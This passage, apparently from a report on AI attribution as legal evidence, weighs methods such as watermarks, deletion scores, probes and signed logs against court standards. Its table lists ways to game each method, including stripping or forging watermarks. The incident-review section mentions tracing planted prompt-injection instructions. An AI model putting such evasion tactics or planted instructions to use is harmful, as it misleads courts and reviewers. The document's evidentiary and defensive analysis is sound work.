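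This rule would not cover "Plot 14", because nobody offers the poem as an expert opinion. It probably would cover software that scored the woman's contribution. One of Furman's examples is a program that compares two artworks for similarity. But simple word-matching software might fall outside the draft's definition of AI, which covers systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions.

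Although the draft has no legal force, its accompanying note lists sensible questions for a judge to ask:

- Has anyone validated the process in circumstances like those of the case?
- What records does the system keep or delete, and can someone reproduce or audit its output?
- Has anyone independent of the developer evaluated it, and can the opponent get access?
- Does the opponent know enough about how and why it works?

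The AttriWiki probes did well on most names, but one did badly on facts about companies and their products, so the overall results would be of little use in a dispute over a product.

England puts more of the burden on forensic practitioners before a criminal trial. Singh and Devi describe a 2023 statutory code that requires them to validate their methods and keep records detailed enough for another competent person to reproduce the work. Separate criminal procedure rules require expert evidence to be objective, unbiased and sufficiently reliable. These rules don't govern a civil dispute over a poem, but few attribution methods could meet the reproducibility requirement without the model provider's cooperation.

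### Use in court so far

Testimony published by U.S. Courts (2026) for a January hearing on Rule 707 suggests there is little case law. One witness searched for cases in which a party offered generative AI's conclusions without an expert and found none. The search did not cover attribution scores, watermarks or AI-text detectors that an expert might present, so it does not show whether parties have used them.

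In the German lyrics case, the parties offered a comparison of the outputs with the lyrics, and in the Genoa case they offered a reconstructed chat session. Both are simpler forms of evidence than attribution results.

### What each method could prove

The next table gives the narrowest useful claim for each method. "Rerun" means an opponent could repeat the test without the provider's weights or watermark key.

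| Method | Claim it can support | Is the error rate known for that claim? | Could an opponent rerun it? | How a party could game it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surprisal ratio | The prompt made this text easier for a particular model to predict | No, though it ranks clear cases well | Yes, on an open model, but the score may differ | Add codes or names that are hard to guess |
| Deletion scores | Without this passage, the model was less likely to write this text | The effect can be measured directly, but separating the user's information from the model's is close to guessing | Only if the provider reveals token probabilities | Repeat a passage so that no single copy scores high |
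| Attention and gradients | These words rank highest by a stated measure of the model's computation | No | No | Choose a favorable baseline or set of attention heads |
| Probes | The hidden state resembles those of answers read from the context | Yes for some single names, no when both sources were sufficient | No | Choose favorable training examples |
| Source report | The model gave this account when asked | As an account of user suggestions, barely better than guessing for some models | Anyone can ask again, but not from the original internal state | Reword the question until the answer suits |
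| Influence functions | This training document affected the output more than another did | Not for large models trained from scratch | No, and they also require the training data | Report only the method with the desired ranking |
| Watermark | A watermarked model chose some of this wording | False alarms can be calculated for a whole text, but single words are unreliable | No | Paraphrase to remove marks, or have a model rewrite human text to add them |
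| Text matching | The two texts share this wording | Almost no error for exact matches, many false alarms for similar meaning | Yes | Write a matching "draft" afterward |
| Input record | The model received this text at this time | No general rate, since it depends on the logging software | Anyone with the public key can check a signature, but not whether inputs are missing | Omit inputs before signing, or paste in someone else's text |
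| Swap test | Changing this detail in the input changes the output | Repeated runs can measure it in each case | Only while the same model version is available | Report only the swaps that worked |

None of these claims establishes the user's share of the output. The most dependable ones concern shared wording and what the model received, and require only modest inferences. A dated draft, a signed log and a word-for-word comparison could together support the finding that the model received the woman's sentence and repeated it.

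In a lawsuit, a court could remove some of the barriers to rerunning a test, for example by ordering a provider to let a neutral expert use its watermark key in confidence.

### When methods disagree

Under the notes to Rule 702, experts may base their testimony on competing methods from the same field. A judge can find one expert reliable without finding the other unreliable.

Two experts may disagree about attribution because they are measuring different things. For the translated note, the surprisal ratio points to the user and a watermark points to the model, and both results can be accurate. If each expert stated exactly what their result is meant to show, much of the apparent conflict would be resolved, and the judge could exclude a result that does not concern the disputed fact.

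Other disagreements are harder to resolve. Schoenegger and Roth found that the low agreement between families of training data attribution methods was consistent across models but varied with the task, so switching models probably would not make the methods agree. Even methods from the same family agreed only moderately when they ranked all the documents. Averaging the results would combine different notions of influence without showing which one the case requires.

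Experts could choose the method, the units and the cutoff before seeing any results, and then disclose every test they ran, to show that they did not just pick the method that most helped their case. The notes to Rule 702 give some support for examining how experts chose their method, because under them judges can consider whether an expert formed an opinion only for the lawsuit and whether the expert accounted for obvious alternative explanations.

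### When the model version is gone

Providers may retire a model before a dispute reaches trial. An expert can run the same test on a newer version, but the result shows how that version responds to the prompt, not how the model that wrote the text responded.

A study of a different attribution problem suggests how much the version can matter. In distillation, developers train one model on another model's answers. In *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined 12 models descended from ones trained on answers from DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, and tested whether different methods could identify DeepSeek-R1 as the source.

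One method compares the probabilities a model gives to text with those from a reference copy saved before distillation. It identified the source of all 12 models on two sets of math questions. When the reference copy was saved after distillation, the method identified the source of only three of the 12 on each set, because that copy had already learned from DeepSeek-R1.

Even with the right copy, the same method identified none of the 12 models on one set of conversational questions and four on another. The paper's own method, SCOUT, needs no saved copy. It compares recurring grammatical patterns in the models' current answers, and it identified the source of all 12 models on all four sets of questions.

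SCOUT's success does not help the woman much, because a persistent style is evidence of something about a model's training but not of what one user typed. To repeat a deletion or swap test on a disputed prompt, an expert would still need the original model. The drafts, the output and an intact log would remain usable without that model.

Singh and Devi report official US advice to treat forensic algorithms as instruments and to preserve their calibration, software version and audit logs. A party who expects a lawsuit should therefore ask the provider early to preserve the model version along with the conversation.

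### When a witness quotes the model

Suppose the woman has no expert but testifies that she asked the model who thought of the leek, and it credited her. *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (Solum, 2026) reproduces a summary by the law professor Jeffrey Bellin, who argues that US evidence rules have a gap for this kind of testimony. In his example, no rule directly prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the perpetrator.

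The title of Bellin's article refers to a "hearsay solution". The hearsay rule restricts the use of out-of-court statements to prove what they assert. Furman's committee doubts that the rule applies to AI, because the rule's usual remedy is to cross-examine the speaker, and nobody can cross-examine a model. The revised Rule 707 would probably apply to the woman's testimony and require proof that the model's answer was reliable.

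That proof would be hard to supply, because frontier models did poorly when Zhou and colleagues tested such statements. It would be even harder if the woman had asked in a new conversation.

A model's statement can still matter for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. In the Walters defamation case, ChatGPT's warnings about errors were relevant because the user had seen them.

### How far the optimistic case holds

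Mezzi, Mertzani and colleagues (2025), in *Who Owns the Output?*, are more hopeful about combining legal and technical tools. They define attribution as connecting an output both to the person who instructed the model and to the training data that made the output possible. They think this could protect intellectual property and hold people accountable, and they propose three use cases to show how.

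One of their examples supports this optimism. Some AI-generated images reproduced the visible watermark of Getty Images, a photo agency. This was strong evidence that the model had trained on Getty's pictures, because a model would be very unlikely to invent that mark. Memorized lyrics are persuasive for the same reason. In both cases, a judge can see the resemblance without relying on an attribution score.

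Attribution results are weaker evidence when an output copies nothing distinctive. In Sindlinger and colleagues' test, at most 35 percent of the top-ranked sentences supported the fact in question. MAGIC's predictions for a full training run were close to chance. These results might justify investigating a document further, but not telling a court that it caused the output.

The link to the person is stronger if the provider has kept good records. An account log can identify the account that sent an instruction, but not who was typing or whether that person wrote the text. Mezzi and colleagues acknowledge that "strong limitations still apply" and that complete attribution is still not possible.

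Better attribution would also leave some legal issues unresolved. Mezzi and colleagues note that US plaintiffs have sued AI companies for removing authors' names and other copyright information from their works. These plaintiffs must show that the company knew, or had reason to know, that the removal would enable or conceal infringement, and an influence score is not evidence of what the company knew.

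### What uses outside court can tolerate

Organizations can use weaker evidence when they can check it before acting and easily correct mistakes. Deletion scores suit incident reviews, which aim to find out why a model misbehaved and stop it from happening again. ContextCite was very good at finding planted instructions, and a reviewer can test each lead by removing the suspect text and running the model again. A false lead wastes little time, but a missed instruction could allow another attack. Reviewers should therefore delete related passages together, since deleting one copy of a repeated instruction can have little effect while another copy remains.

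An **internal audit** often concerns a pattern across many answers. A bank might want to know how often its chatbot follows the documents it retrieves. It could test this by altering a figure in a sample of those documents and counting how often the answers change. The auditors can tolerate some wrong labels if they know roughly how common the errors are. But they need complete logs, because missing instructions could bias every result in the same direction. If the bank later uses the findings to discipline an employee or defend a lawsuit, it will need stronger evidence about the particular answer at issue.

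Academic misconduct hearings can tolerate far less error, even though they are less formal than trials, because a mistake can seriously harm a student. Suppose a university checks 10,000 essays that students wrote themselves and flags any whose watermark score is three standard errors above the average for unmarked text. It would flag about 14 by chance. At four standard errors, it would expect to flag fewer than one, but it would miss more of the texts with weak watermarks.

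A correct detection can also lead to a wrong accusation. A student who wrote an essay in Spanish and had a model translate it would submit heavily watermarked text, and whether that was misconduct depends on the course rules. A score should therefore be a reason to examine drafts, writing logs and the student's explanation, not the basis for deciding the case. An AI-text detector is an even weaker basis for an accusation, since one classified the US Constitution as machine-written.

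A royalty scheme can tolerate large errors on single outputs if they are random. If a method's estimate of a musician's contribution is typically off by 20 percentage points in either direction, the typical error in the average over 10,000 independent outputs would be only 0.2 points. But if the method consistently overestimates the contribution of one kind of recording by 5 points, averaging over more outputs will not reduce that error.

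The parties to a royalty scheme can also agree in advance on what counts as a contribution, which a court usually cannot do for them. They might pay for every recording the system receives, or only for recordings that change the result in swap tests. The first option is simpler, but on ACE-Step it would reward context recordings that hardly affect the harmony. Any published formula would also give people a reason to inflate their measured contribution, much as random codes inflate the surprisal ratio, so the scheme would need regular checks and a way to dispute payments.
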